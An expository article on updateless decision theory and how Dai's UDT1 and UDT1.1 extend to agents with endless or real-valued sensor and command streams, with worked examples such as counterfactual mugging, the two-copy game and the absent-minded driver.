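# Updateless decision theory and AI systems with continuous input and output streams

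## What does updateless decision theory take in and give out?

Updateless decision theory (UDT) is a family of theories of rational choice. An agent following one of them does whatever scores best by the beliefs it started with, and still counts situations that its observations have since ruled out. Wei Dai presented the original version in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), a post on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI. The entry *Updateless decision theories* in Arbital, an online encyclopedia, lists Vladimir Nesov as co-inventor.

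In most decision theories, an agent starts with a prior (the probabilities it assigns to possible situations before it observes anything), updates it by ruling out whatever its observations contradict, and takes the action with the highest expected utility under the updated probabilities. Such an agent can make choices that its earlier self would have wanted to prevent. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* presents this as the problem that UDT should solve, and gives an example in which Alice warns Bob that she will hunt him down if he steals from her. Once he has stolen, revenge only makes her worse off, so if she reasons from the present moment she lets it go, and if Bob foresees this, he has no reason to hold back. Alice does better overall if she is the sort of person who follows through, provided that Bob seldom steals from such people. She lacks dynamic consistency, which holds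 when an agent's earlier self endorses the choices its later self will make. An AI system without it has a reason to rewrite its own code, which is risky.

Dai stated the theory for an algorithm that receives one finite string and returns one finite string. Few machines that act in the physical world work this way, because their sensors keep producing readings and their motors keep needing commands. "Continuous" can mean here that a stream never ends, or that the readings, the outputs or time itself vary over the real numbers. Either can occur without the other. A thermometer that reports a whole number of degrees every minute forever produces an endless stream of discrete readings, and a device that measures one exact voltage and then switches off produces a single real-valued reading.

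### The 2009 version

Dai asks the reader to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm. The algorithm has its own source code, S, and a bit string, X, that holds all its memories and sensory data, and it must choose an output string, Y. Anything the system has kept from its past must therefore already be in X when the algorithm chooses.

If S returns Y on input X, any program that calls S on X receives Y instead of some other string Z, and one can trace the difference through the rest of that program's run. The choice of Y also affects programs that never call S. If another subroutine S′ always returns what S returns, then choosing the output of S also determines the output of S′. The same is true of a subroutine that returns only the first bit of S's output. The theory accounts for predictions of the agent in this way, since a good predictor is a piece of code whose result depends logically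 on S.

Dai then treats the physical universe as a world program, a program that contains S. The AI can't be sure which program the universe is, so its designers give it a list, P1, P2, P3 and so on. They also give it a utility function U over vectors of the form ⟨E1, E2, E3, …⟩, where each Ei is an execution history of Pi (everything that happens when Pi runs). In the simple case, what the agent wants from one program doesn't depend on what happens in another. Its preferences can then be represented by a probability for each program and a utility for each history, with the probabilities serving as a prior.

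The remaining part is the mathematical intuition, a subroutine that Dai leaves unspecified. For each candidate output Y it supplies a probability distribution P_Y over vectors of histories, which estimates how all the programs would run if S returned Y on input X. The algorithm scores each output by

EU(Y) = Σ P_Y(⟨E1, E2, E3, …⟩) · U(⟨E1, E2, E3, …⟩),

where the sum runs over all the vectors, and it returns the Y with the highest score. This is UDT1.

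The agent needs probabilities even though the programs and the source code are fully determined, because it hasn't carried out the computations that would show how the programs run. Dai calls handling this logical uncertainty an open problem and offers expected utility as a placeholder until someone solves it.

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) describes a version of updateless decision theory that searches for proofs. It takes a finite set of policies and a finite list of outcomes, ranked from best to worst. For each outcome, starting with the best, it goes through the policies and stops at the first one for which Peano arithmetic (the standard axioms for whole numbers) proves that choosing it leads to that outcome. No computer could run this, because it needs an oracle that decides whether a proof exists. It also fails when outcomes depend on chance, because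 then there is no proof to find.

An agent that searches for proofs can also choose the worse option because of what it proves about the better one. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) discusses an agent that can take 5 dollars or 10, and that takes the 5 if it finds a proof that the 5 pays more. Consider the sentence "if the agent takes 5 it gets 5, and if it takes 10 it gets 0". If the agent takes the 5, the sentence is true, because logic counts a conditional with a false premise as true. A proof of the sentence would make the agent take the 5, and so would make the sentence true. Löb's theorem states that if one can prove that a proof of a claim would make the claim true, one can prove the claim. Given enough time, the agent finds the proof and takes the 5. A working mathematical intuition would have to avoid conclusions like this one, and UDT1 does not specify how.

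### Counterfactual mugging

Dai's main example is the counterfactual mugging problem. Omega, a reliable predictor, tosses a fair coin. On heads it asks the agent for 100 dollars. On tails it pays the agent 10,000 dollars, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. The question is whether the agent should pay once the coin has landed heads.

Dai writes the problem as a short world program that runs once for each side of the coin, with a starting balance of 100 dollars. In the heads run, the program calls S on the input "heads" and subtracts 100 if S pays. In the tails run, it calls a routine that examines S to predict its output on "heads", and adds 10,000 if the prediction is that S pays. With a perfect predictor, the final balance if S pays on "heads" is 0 dollars in the heads run and 10,100 in the tails run. If S refuses, it is 100 in both.

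| What S returns on "heads" | Balance after heads | Balance after tails | Expected balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay 100 | 0 | 10,100 | 5,050 |
| Refuse | 100 | 100 | 100 |

UDT1 pays. An agent that updates on the coin would ignore the tails column, compare paying 0 with paying 100, and refuse. If offered a binding commitment before the toss, though, the same agent would have seen the value of agreeing to pay.

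The predictor needn't be close to perfect. Let p be the probability that it predicts payment when S would pay, and q the probability that it predicts payment when S would refuse. Paying is worth 50 + 5,000p and refusing is worth 100 + 5,000q, so paying is better when p exceeds q by more than one percentage point.

The algorithm uses the input "heads" to find the place in the world program where its answer will take effect, but it doesn't update on that input by setting the probability of tails to zero and rescaling the rest. In many problems, updating would make no difference. If a world program never calls S on the input received, and nothing else in it depends on what S would return there, then it adds the same amount to the score of every output and can't alter their ranking. The algorithm can ignore that program, as an updating agent would. The tails run of the mugging is different because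 the prediction routine makes its payoff depend on the agent's answer to "heads". Ignoring that run loses 4,950 dollars of expected value.

Another example in the same post shows UDT1 reproducing ordinary learning. An urn holds five red and five white balls, and before each draw the AI states a probability that the ball will be red, which is scored logarithmically for accuracy. The world program calls S ten times, each time on the list of balls drawn so far. Averaged over all possible drawing orders, the best rule is to return the fraction of the remaining balls that are red, which is one half at the start, four ninths after one red ball, and three eighths after two. To an observer this looks like Bayesian updating, but the agent is applying one fixed rule from histories (the finite sequences of observations received so far) to outputs, and that rule scores well by the original prior. The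 urn is the post's closest example to a data stream, although it ends after ten balls.

AlephNeil's *What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?* (2010) uses trees to show when an agent can safely update. Each tree represents a decision problem, with points where the player moves and points where chance moves. If those are the only kinds of point, the player forgets nothing and the game is sure to end after finitely many moves, then the player can update at every step and work backwards from the end without losing anything. This method fails once the tree contains what the post calls "telepathic robots", parts of the world whose behaviour depends on the player's strategy for a situation whether or not the player ever reaches it. Arbital similarly describes updateless theories as suited to problems where the payoff depends on what the agent would do given any input, including inputs it never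 gets. An environment of this kind is called policy-dependent.

A shrewd opponent can predict an agent's policy without telepathy. In a card game that Demski and Garrabrant describe, Alice draws a card that is high or low with equal chance and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability p that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. He has an incentive to be accurate, and he reasons well about Alice. If she draws a low card and shows it, she loses nothing. But if her policy is to show low cards and hide high ones, Bob can infer that a hidden card is high. She then loses a dollar whenever she draws a high card, for an average loss of 50 cents. If she never shows her card, Bob's probability stays at one half and she loses 25 cents every time. Bob can't see Alice's source code or her face, but he only has to know what sort of player she is.

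### From single outputs to whole mappings

Dai found a flaw in UDT1 within a few months. UDT1 picks the best output for the input it has received, which works only if good choices on separate inputs add up to a good strategy. *Explicit Optimization of Global Strategy (Fixing a Bug in UDT1)*, which Dai published in February 2010, gives a game in which they don't.

Two copies of the same algorithm play a game. One receives the input 1, the other receives the input 2, and each must return A or B. Each copy gets 10 dollars if the outputs differ and nothing if they match. Both copies care about their combined winnings.

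To score output A, the copy that received 1 needs to estimate what the other copy will return on 2. If it assumes the other copy will do the same thing because it runs the same code, then A and B both lead to a match and are worth 0. If it treats the other copy's output as a coin toss, A and B are each worth 10 on average. Either way the two outputs tie, and the copy that received 2 reaches the same tie by the same reasoning. If the code breaks ties by a fixed rule, such as taking the first output in the alphabet, both copies return A and the total is 0. The copies could in principle act differently because their inputs differ, but the local calculation doesn't use that difference.

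UDT1.1, Dai's correction, sets the input aside and compares complete mappings from inputs to outputs. This game has four.

| Output on input 1 | Output on input 2 | Total payoff |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | 0 |
| A | B | 20 |
| B | A | 20 |
| B | B | 0 |

There is a tie here too, between the two middle rows, but it is harmless because both copies perform the same calculation over the same four rows. A fixed tie-breaking rule therefore leads them to the same row, say the one that gives A on 1 and B on 2. Each copy looks at its own input only after choosing the row, and then returns the matching entry.

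UDT1 plays the game perfectly if we give it a mathematical intuition that is certain the other copy returns B when UDT1's own input is 1, and A when its own input is 2. But whoever writes this intuition has already solved the game, and UDT1 provides no way to find the solution.

The problem can also arise without ties. In a variant from LessWrong, someone tosses a coin, shows the agent the result and offers it a choice between $10 and $20. The agent gets nothing if a simulation of it that saw the other side of the coin would have chosen differently. Suppose the agent treats the simulation's choice as independent of its own and assigns probability r to the simulation taking $10. Taking $10 is then worth 10r, and taking $20 is worth 20(1 − r). If r is above 2/3, the agent takes $10, and the simulation does the same for the same reason. Each choice is right given the other, but the agent gets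 $10 when it could have had $20. UDT1.1 compares the mappings from inputs to outputs directly, so it takes $20 whichever side of the coin it sees.

Tyrrell McAllister, in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, a short note from 2011, wrote both versions out formally. For UDT1 one specifies a set of possible inputs, a set of possible outputs, the possible execution histories of each world program, a utility function U over sequences E of such histories, and the mathematical intuition M. Here M(X, Y, E) is the probability that the programs would run as E describes if the algorithm returned Y on X. For UDT1.1 one adds a set I of mappings that the algorithm might be implementing, and M now takes a whole mapping f in place of the pair X and Y. The algorithm computes

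EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) · U(E)

for every f in I, with the sum over all E. It finds the mapping f∗ with the highest value, and on receiving X it returns f∗(X). M needn't have the source code of the world programs, so long as it can put probabilities on how they would run.

McAllister points out that the calculation of f∗ depends on no input. The agent could therefore do all its deliberation before the first observation, and an algorithm that remembers f∗ never has to calculate an expected utility again. This makes the theory tidy, but it requires a lot of the agent at the start. Demski and Garrabrant object that UDT makes sense only if the earlier self can foresee every possible situation, while a realistic agent has to be able to think of new ones.

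UDT1.1 combines the choice of a whole mapping with the view, carried over from Dai's 2009 post, that an agent's choice affects every computation logically tied to S. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) treats the two as independent. It classes a theory as updateless if the theory selects the agent's decision rule without conditioning on the observation, whether it evaluates rules evidentially, causally or functionally. Evidential evaluation treats the choice as evidence about the world, causal evaluation counts only what the choice brings about, and functional evaluation intervenes on the output of the decision algorithm wherever that algorithm appears. For example, updateless evidential theory cooperates in a prisoner's dilemma where updateless causal theory defects. The difficulties that streams create come mostly from the choice of a whole mapping, so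 they arise for all three kinds of updateless theory.

### A system that keeps running

For example, a robot arm might sort parcels in a warehouse, with no set end to the job. A camera delivers thirty images a second, and sensors in the joints report angle and load a thousand times a second. These reports are rounded samples of quantities that vary smoothly. The motors need a new command every few milliseconds. If none arrives, the arm continues with the last one or sags under its load, so sending no command is also an output. The robot can store only a small part of what it senses, so it keeps summaries and discards the rest. Working out how to lift an awkward parcel takes half a second, during which five hundred new readings arrive from each joint and the belt keeps moving.

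UDT1.1 covers a single call that receives X and returns f∗(X). The robot's commands, however, change what it senses next, and people dispute whether a mapping from inputs to outputs can express this interaction. A finite set of mappings always has a best member, but an endless stream or real-valued readings can give infinitely many mappings, and then there may be no best one. Even in the finite case, the number of mappings is the number of outputs raised to the power of the number of inputs, so searching all of them is infeasible for any system with a camera. The formalism also assumes that computing f∗ takes no time, but parcels keep moving past the robot while it computes.

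Updateless decision theory also lacks a definition of the agent's physical boundary. Soares and Fallenstein assume that someone has already identified the agent's possible actions and observations, and they leave open how to do it. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical model of an ideal learning agent, repeatedly sends an action to its environment and receives an observation and a reward through predefined channels. Demski and Garrabrant stress that a physical machine has no such channels by definition, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) likewise treats an embedded agent's policy as a process unfolding within the universe. When a motor in the sorting robot warms the joint sensor beside it, the motor sends an output and changes an input at once, and someone has to decide whether that heat belongs in X, in Y or in the world program.

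## Can a table of inputs and outputs describe a system that never stops reading?

In June 2010 McAllister published *UDT agents as deontologists*, a post suggesting that we picture a UDT agent as caring only whether each of its acts is right by a fixed, built-in rule. The post links to a formal description of UDT that treats a strategy as a mapping from a set X of inputs to a set Y of outputs. In the comments, Vladimir Nesov objected that a strategy can be interactive. It takes an input and produces an output, the environment prepares another input that depends on this output, and so on. He preferred to specify strategies as programs, without fixed input or output types.

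McAllister thought the right mapping could capture all of this. The candidates could be giant lookup tables, which list an output for every possible input. Nesov repeated that a single mapping can't represent an interactive strategy. Dai asked why not, and added that in both UDT1 and UDT1.1, the input X contains all of the agent's memories and its current perceptions. Nesov instead proposed that the agent decide one local action at a time.

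Dai's clarification resolves the objection for an agent that forgets nothing, but it has problems with agents that forget, as every physical agent does.

### One row for every history

For example, a robot gripper might have a sensor that reads 1 when it touches a parcel and 0 when it doesn't, and three commands: close, lift and move on. Here is the start of a policy for the gripper.

| Readings so far | Command |
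|---|---|
| 0 | close |
| 1 | lift |
| 0, 0 | move on |
| 0, 1 | lift |
| 1, 0 | close |
| 1, 1 | lift |

A current reading of 0 can lead to different commands, depending on the previous reading. After readings of 0, 0, the gripper has closed on nothing, so it moves on. After 1, 0, it has dropped something, so it tries again. The table covers all of the interaction Nesov had in mind. If the first reading is 0, the gripper closes, and the next reading depends on whether a parcel was there. That reading determines which row applies next, and the table already has a command in that row.

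The histories form a tree in which each history branches into those that extend it by one reading. A run of the system follows a single path down the tree without end. The table has infinitely many rows, but each row contains a finite history, so the agent never has to take in an infinite input before it acts.

The same construction works for any deterministic system whose outputs depend only on the past. Let F be a rule that turns an endless stream of readings into an endless stream of commands, and suppose that any two streams with the same first t readings get the same first t commands. The command for a history of length t is then command number t in F's output on any endless stream that begins with that history. The choice of stream doesn't matter, because command t doesn't depend on later readings. So F determines a function f from finite histories to commands. Conversely, applying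 f to the first reading, then to the first two, and so on gives back F. *Agents and Environments*, a chapter of an AI textbook, relies on this equivalence when it defines a "transduction" both as a function from the agent's history to its next command and as a causal function from whole streams of percepts to whole streams of commands.

The textbook includes the agent's own past commands in the history. A policy that randomises needs them, but a deterministic one doesn't, since the policy and the readings determine what the agent did. If the gripper tosses a coin to decide which edge of a parcel to grab, its next command has to depend on how the coin landed, and the touch sensor may not reveal that.

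The urn example in *Towards a New Decision Theory* already has this form, since its world program calls S(history) before each draw. The table below shows the first rows of the best policy.

| History | Predicted probability of red |
|---|---|
| (empty) | 5/10 |
| red | 4/9 |
| white | 5/9 |
| red, red | 3/8 |
| red, white | 4/8 |
| white, red | 4/8 |
| white, white | 5/8 |

For each ball, S scores the base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to the colour that came up. Its total over all ten balls in the post's sample run is about −7.98. The total is the same on every run, because there are 252 equally likely orders of colours, S's predictions multiply to a probability of 1/252 for each order, and log₂(1/252) is about −7.98. If S ignored its history, it could do no better than predict one half every time, for a total of −10, so using the history improves the total by about two bits.

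Dai also suggests that S could find good predictions crudely, by generating a random function from histories to predictions, computing its average score, and repeating this many times. These functions are the tables that McAllister later proposed. The urn isn't interactive, since the predictions don't influence the draws. But one could easily change the program so that each prediction decides which of two urns supplies the next ball, and the program would still call S(history).

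Part of Nesov's objection still holds. A table fixes in advance what counts as an input and an output, and it leaves out everything about how the agent arrives at its answers. That's enough for counterfactual mugging, where Omega cares only about what S would return, but not for an environment that reacts to how long S takes or to the text of S's source code.

### Interaction as the starting point

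The definition of a strategy can also include the back-and-forth between inputs and outputs. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) does this with an object called a transducer. Given a finite set I of inputs and a finite set O of outputs, a transducer is a pair (p, t), where p is a probability distribution over O and t is a rule that takes an input and an output to a new transducer. The transducer draws an output from p, receives an input, and becomes the transducer that t gives for that pair. The new transducer then does the same.

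The definition is coinductive. It uses transducers to define transducers, which looks circular, and it has no simplest case to start from. Instead, it describes a transducer by what one can observe at each step, which suits a process that never ends.

McGregor and colleagues prove that transducers are equivalent to a probabilistic version of the history table. For each n, let pₙ(o ‖ i) be the probability of the output string o given the input string i, where i has n entries. The string o has n + 1 entries, because a transducer gives its first output before it receives anything. The functions must satisfy

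Σ pₙ₊₁(o·o′ ‖ i·i′) = pₙ(o ‖ i),

where o′ and i′ are one further output and one further input, and the sum runs over all values of o′. The right-hand side doesn't contain i′, so the newest input can't affect outputs that have already occurred. In an earlier version of the work, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024), in *Formalising the intentional stance*, put the condition in words: the output at time t is independent of all inputs received after time t − 1. The textbook's convention differs slightly, since it lets an agent observe and act in the same moment if the time steps are long enough.

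The urn example shows one advantage of transducers over the table. The initial transducer outputs 5/10. If the first ball is red, it turns into a transducer that outputs 4/9, and if the ball is white, into one that outputs 5/9. The histories "red, white" and "white, red" lead to the same transducer, because S should behave identically after either one, but the table needs a separate row for each. Transducers make it obvious that S only has to track how many red and how many white balls remain.

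A second advantage matters more for decision theory. What remains of a transducer after any number of steps is also a transducer, so one can ask whether a policy that was optimal at the start is still optimal for the rest of the run. McGregor and colleagues study this for agents that try to make some success event happen at least once. They model the environment as a transducer too, which receives the agent's actions and returns sensor values. If there are no restrictions on the policy, it remains optimal, provided that one updates the environment by Bayes' rule on the actions and sensor values so far and on the assumption that success hasn't happened yet. (If it has, nothing the agent does now matters.) This is a version of Bellman's principle of optimality from dynamic programming.

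The theorem doesn't justify updating in general, because it covers only environments that receive only the actions the agent actually takes. In counterfactual mugging, Omega's payment after tails depends on what S would have done after heads, so no such environment can represent Omega and the theorem doesn't apply.

A table of histories with probabilistic entries can also reproduce anything a transducer does. The transducer's inputs and outputs still come from finite sets, and time still moves in steps. If Nesov was right that a mapping can't represent an interactive strategy, a transducer with the same inputs and outputs can't either.

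### When two moments share one input

An agent can use a table of histories to choose what to do after ten million readings only if it still has those readings, or a good enough summary of them. *Agents and Environments* makes the same point about the transductions it defines, which nobody can implement directly because an agent has access only to its current percepts and what it has remembered. The chapter therefore describes a controller by two functions of the current memory state s and percept p. The function remember(s, p) returns the next memory state, and command(s, p) returns a command.

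The chapter's example is a household agent that buys toilet paper. One of its rules is to order 48 rolls when it has under 60 left and the price has fallen below 90 per cent of the 20-day average. To follow this rule exactly, the agent has to store 20 prices. A simpler controller stores one running estimate and moves it a twentieth of the way towards the new price each day. The estimate gives more weight to recent prices, so it isn't the true average. Many different price histories produce the same estimate, and the controller has to treat them all alike.

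For a real machine, Dai's X (the memory plus the current perceptions) can be the same at two different moments. The best-known problem of this kind is the absent-minded driver, introduced by the economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein. A driver reaches an intersection where she can exit, for a payoff of 0, or continue to a second intersection. At the second, the payoff is 4 for exiting and 1 for continuing. The two intersections look identical, and the driver can't remember whether she has already passed one.

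A deterministic table has a single row for both intersections. If it contains "exit" she gets 0, and if it contains "continue" she gets 1. She can do better by randomising. If she continues with probability p each time, her expected payoff is

0·(1 − p) + 4·p(1 − p) + 1·p² = 4p − 3p².

As Arbital's *Absent-Minded Driver dilemma* shows, the derivative 4 − 6p is zero at p = 2/3, where the payoff is 4/3.

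UDT handles this with a world program that calls S up to twice on the same X. Each call also passes S a fresh random string so that S can randomise. If S returns "exit" at the first call, the payoff is 0. Otherwise the program calls S again, and the payoff is 4 for "exit" and 1 for "continue". The average payoff over all the strings is highest when S exits on one third of them, and any third gives the same average. UDT1.1 chooses the whole mapping from strings to actions, so it can pick one third with a fixed tie-breaking rule and use it at both intersections.

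The strings must be independent. If the driver tosses one coin before the trip and obeys it at both intersections, she either exits immediately or never exits, so her payoff is at most 1. Harold Kuhn proved that a player who forgets nothing can achieve the same results by randomising once at the start as by randomising at each step, but his theorem does not apply to the absent-minded driver.

UDT never asks which intersection the driver is at. An agent that does ask can get into difficulties. On the plan with p = 2/3, she always reaches the first intersection and reaches the second on two trips out of three, so she might put the probability of being at the first at 3/5. Suppose that she now reconsiders p, and weights the payoff from each intersection accordingly:

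(3/5)(4p − 3p²) + (2/5)(4 − 3p).

This is highest at p = 1/3, so she seems to have a reason to abandon her plan. If she uses p = 1/3 at both intersections, her expected payoff drops from 4/3 to 1, the same as if she always continued.

Piccione and Rubinstein saw a paradox here. Aumann, Hart and Perry, in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, reply that the considerations at the planning stage and on the road differ but are not inconsistent. One can check this by letting the driver change only her choice at her current intersection, keeping p = 2/3 at the other. Continuing is worth (3/5)·2 + (2/5)·1, and exiting is worth (3/5)·0 + (2/5)·4. Both equal 8/5, so she has no reason to depart from the plan. This check requires her to have found the plan already. An agent that follows UDT can recompute the plan at each intersection, get the same answer and act on it, without needing the figure 3/5.

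### Writing to memory is an output

In the urn program, the world program appends each ball to the list, so S gets a perfect record of the past and has no influence over what the record contains. A machine with limited storage has to decide what to keep, and that decision affects its later inputs as much as any motor command does. In such a machine, S takes a memory state and a reading and returns a command and a new memory state. UDT1.1 can handle this without modification, because the mapping it chooses can have two columns of outputs instead of one, and the world program can carry the memory from one call to the next.

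If the driver has a notepad with room for one mark, for example, her best policy is to continue and make a mark if the page is blank, and to exit if she finds a mark. Her payoff is then 4, three times what she gets without the notepad. If the ink fades before the second intersection with probability e, and she continues on a blank page with probability p, her expected payoff is 4p − 3ep². As long as e is below 2/3, she should always continue on a blank page, for a payoff of 4 − 3e. If e is above 2/3, she should randomise again, with p = 2/(3e). Her payoff is then 4/(3e), which falls to 4/3, the same as without the notepad, when the ink always fades. How she should act on a blank page depends on how well the notepad works, so she has to choose what to do and what to write jointly.

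Engineers often fix the memory rule first and then look for the best commands given that rule, which can lose most of the value. If the notepad automatically recorded the colour of the last passing car, the driver could again do no better than 4/3.

Limited memory can also make an agent's later preferences conflict with its original plan, even in a world without predictors. McGregor and colleagues construct an example in which a sensor shows one of n numbers at each step, and the agent has n memory states. The agent can name any of the n numbers or take one extra action. It can succeed only if it takes the extra action first. After that, it should keep repeating the number it has just seen, and each step brings some chance of success, which is smallest for the number n. If it takes the extra action again, it gets one final chance to succeed, with probability one half. Any other mistake makes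 success impossible.

To repeat every number perfectly, the agent needs all n states, each producing a different number, but it also needs a state that produces the opening action. The best plan gives up on the number n and takes the last chance whenever that number appears. After the opening, this is no longer the best way to use n states. McGregor and colleagues compare it with a policy that repeats every number but has a tiny probability of taking the opening action in the state for n. That policy nearly always fails at the first step, but when it gets through, it succeeds almost every time.

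An updateless agent limited to n states keeps to the original plan because the alternative scores very badly when evaluated from the start. An agent that searched again for the best n-state policy after the opening would prefer to switch. But switching at that point requires something to record that the opening is over, and if the agent had room for that record, it had more than n states to begin with.

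## Can the system choose one output at a time instead of a whole policy?

UDT1.1 chooses the command for every history before using any of them. A controller needs only the command for its current history, and it would be simpler to build if it could compute that command when needed. In many environments, this can produce the same commands as the best policy. In others, the policy as a whole can be poor even though each command is the best choice given the others.

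In *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*, Schwarz calls a plan rationally choosable if the agent could rationally settle on it in advance, sure that it would follow through. A plan is rationally implementable if the agent could rationally follow it at each choice point. Dynamic consistency, in Schwarz's sense, means that the choosable plans are exactly the implementable ones.

### When working backwards is enough

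As an example with invented numbers, suppose the gripper handles a parcel in two steps. It first grabs either fast or slowly. A fast grab holds the parcel with probability 0.6, and a slow grab holds it with probability 0.9 but loses 1 point to delay. Then the touch sensor reads 1 or 0. After a 1, lifting is worth 10 points and grabbing again is worth 5. After a 0, grabbing again is worth 4 and moving on is worth 0.

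Backward induction finds the best of the eight policies with three comparisons, starting with the last commands. After a 1, the gripper should lift, which earns 10 points, and after a 0, it should grab again, which earns 4. A fast first grab is therefore worth 0.6·10 + 0.4·4 = 7.6 and a slow one is worth 0.9·10 + 0.1·4 − 1 = 8.4, so the gripper should grab slowly.

The method works because runs that never reach a row of the table can't affect which command is best there, which is also why updating is harmless in such problems. Paul Christiano made the general point in a comment on *Some work on connecting UDT and Reinforcement Learning*, a 2015 post by IAFF-User-111. UDT can be told apart from causal decision theory (CDT), which counts only what an act causes, only if the choice of policy is informative about something beyond the causal effects of following it.

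A LessWrong commenter stated that CDT and UDT agree when the inputs have the same ordering in all execution histories and the world program calls the strategy only on strictly increasing inputs. A system that keeps a complete record meets this condition, because each call includes a longer history than the one before.

Taken literally, though, the condition is too weak. The two-copy game from Dai's 2010 post meets it, because the game calls S once on 1 and once on 2, but copies that choose separately can both return A and get nothing. If the second copy's input included the first copy's answer, the second copy would return the other letter. So the inputs must also include whatever matters about earlier outputs, as complete histories do.

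A predictor can break the ordering by running the agent in advance. In Newcomb's problem, a transparent box holds 1,000 dollars. An opaque box holds 1,000,000 dollars if the predictor expects the agent to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. If the predictor runs S on the same input that S receives later, the world program calls S twice on that input. An agent that works backwards from the final choice treats the contents of the boxes as fixed and takes both. The predictor's run gives the same answer, so the opaque box is empty and the agent gets 1,000 dollars instead of 1,000,000.

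In counterfactual mugging, the result depends on how Omega predicts. If Omega runs S on "heads", then each side of the coin produces exactly one call, and the ordering holds. An agent that knows this can't infer from the input "heads" that the coin landed heads, because it may be inside Omega's prediction after tails. Paying brings 10,000 dollars half the time and costs 100 dollars the other half, so even an agent that updates will pay. If Omega reads the source code without running it, the agent can infer that the coin landed heads, and an agent that updates will refuse to pay.

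### Nesov's local decisions

After objecting to McAllister's tables in 2010, Nesov suggested how an agent might decide without choosing a strategy. The agent's program, together with its memories and observations, describes where in the environment its decision takes effect. The agent considers statements such as "this program, with this memory, takes action 1 now", which leave open what it does anywhere else, and estimates what would follow from each. These estimates already account for its other actions, past and future, because those actions are part of the environment it is reasoning about. The agent decides "one bit at a time" and treats a copy of itself as part of the environment too.

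Dai answered that UDT1 already chose one output at a time, and that he had switched to choosing whole mappings because of the two-copy game. Nesov thought Dai was wrong to assume symmetry. He argued that S really returns only one of the outputs on 1, so supposing that it returns the other contradicts the facts about S. Therefore "if S returns A on 1, it returns B on 2" doesn't imply "if S returns B on 1, it returns A on 2". Dai replied that something in the algorithm has to treat the two cases differently, and that he could find nothing in UDT1 that does.

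McAllister tried to put the difference into the mathematical intuition by making each copy certain of the other's output. The formalism in McAllister's later write-up permits this, but Nesov called it cheating because whoever writes such an intuition has already solved the game.

McAllister responded with conditions that don't mention winning. The intuition must assign certainty to one execution history for each input and output. Its prediction must be correct for the output that the algorithm actually returns. And if someone altered a single output, the resulting history must be the one the intuition had predicted for that alteration. He checked the cases and found that only two intuitions meet these conditions, one for each way of returning different letters, and both earn the full $20.

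Nesov still objected that a builder can't choose the intuition's conclusions for one game, because the intuition is a general algorithm for reasoning about programs. When nothing determines which copy returns A, it should be uncertain. He allowed that it might contain information that slightly favors one possibility, perhaps by enough. McAllister wasn't optimistic that his conditions would suffice in general.

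He was right to doubt it, because together the conditions only require each output to be the best one while the other stays fixed. In the two-copy game, any pair of definite outputs with this property is also the best pair overall, but this isn't true of games in general.

### One agent as several players

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. We can apply this to a single agent by treating each situation it might face as a separate player and giving every player the agent's utility function. Game theorists call this a common-payoff game. *Solving Common-Payoff Games with Approximate Policy Iteration* (2021) uses the term for control problems in which several decision makers can't share all their information, often because they are far apart. Here, they may be unable to share it because they act at different times and the agent has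 a small memory.

Dai was already thinking in these terms seven years before UDT. *SSA and game theory* (Dai 2002) describes two copies of a person who each choose between two options. Their choices jointly determine which prizes the person wins. Both choosing option 1 is an equilibrium, but depending on the person's tastes, both choosing the inferior option 2 can be one too. Dai answered that the copies can coordinate on the better equilibrium, either ahead of time or implicitly.

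On LessWrong, contributors have described UDT as a Nash equilibrium of such a game. If everyone shares one utility function and follows the policy with the highest expected utility, nobody can gain by deviating, because any change that helped one player would help them all, so the policy would not have been the best. This gives a version of UDT that needs no proofs about other minds. Each player follows the simplest of the best equilibria, however its beliefs change during play, and expects the others to do the same because they have no reason to deviate. Following the best joint policy can be a mistake if the others don't follow it. The argument also doesn't apply to the prisoner's dilemma, where the players want different things.

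The same discussion contains a game with a bad equilibrium. Alice and Bob sit in separate rooms, each with two numbered buttons.

| | Bob presses 1 | Bob presses 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Alice presses 1 | 100 each | 0 |
| Alice presses 2 | 0 | 200 each |

If both are set to press 1, switching only one of them lowers the payoff from 100 to 0, so no single change helps, even though switching both would raise it to 200. The agent that settled for $10 in the coin-toss game had the same problem. McAllister's conditions allow an intuition on which both are certain of pressing 1.

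A single machine can be both players. Suppose the sorting robot puts a parcel on shelf 1 or shelf 2 in the evening, keeps no record of which, and checks one shelf for it in the morning. Shelf 2 is better for the parcel. But if the robot stores the parcel on shelf 1 because it will look there, and looks there because it stored the parcel there, neither choice is a mistake given the other.

UDT1 solves the button game if Alice and Bob are copies that receive the same input. A single output then determines both presses, so UDT1 compares 100 with 200. UDT1 has trouble when the inputs differ, as the robot's evening and morning readings do.

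Some games with differing inputs have no bad equilibrium. In another game from the discussion, an experimenter tells each player which button to press. Each player wins $500 if both obey, $100 if only one obeys, and nothing if neither does. Obeying is better whatever the other player does, so changing one entry at a time leads to the best policy. A version of UDT1 that acts only on proofs can still fail here, because the payoff also depends on its output for an input it didn't receive, and it may have no proof of what that output would be. UDT1.1 handles both games by comparing complete mappings.

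### What every best policy satisfies

*In memoryless Cartesian environments, every UDT policy is a CDT+SIA policy* (Taylor, 2016) proves a result about choosing one action at a time. The agent sees an observation at each step and must act on that alone. The environment moves between states until it reaches a final one, which has a utility. A robot's memory can count as part of the observation, so the setting includes machines that store information. The proof assumes that the expected number of steps is finite from every state and under every policy. This excludes a system that runs forever, but a fixed chance of shutdown at each step would satisfy the assumption.

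SIA stands for the self-indication assumption, a rule for how likely an agent should think it is to be in each of several places that look the same. In this setting, it weights each state s by F(s), the expected number of times the agent visits it under its current policy. Let Q(s, a) be the expected utility of taking action a once in state s and following the policy everywhere else. A policy is locally optimal if every action it sometimes takes on an observation maximises

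Σ F(s) · Q(s, a),

where the sum runs over the states that produce the observation.

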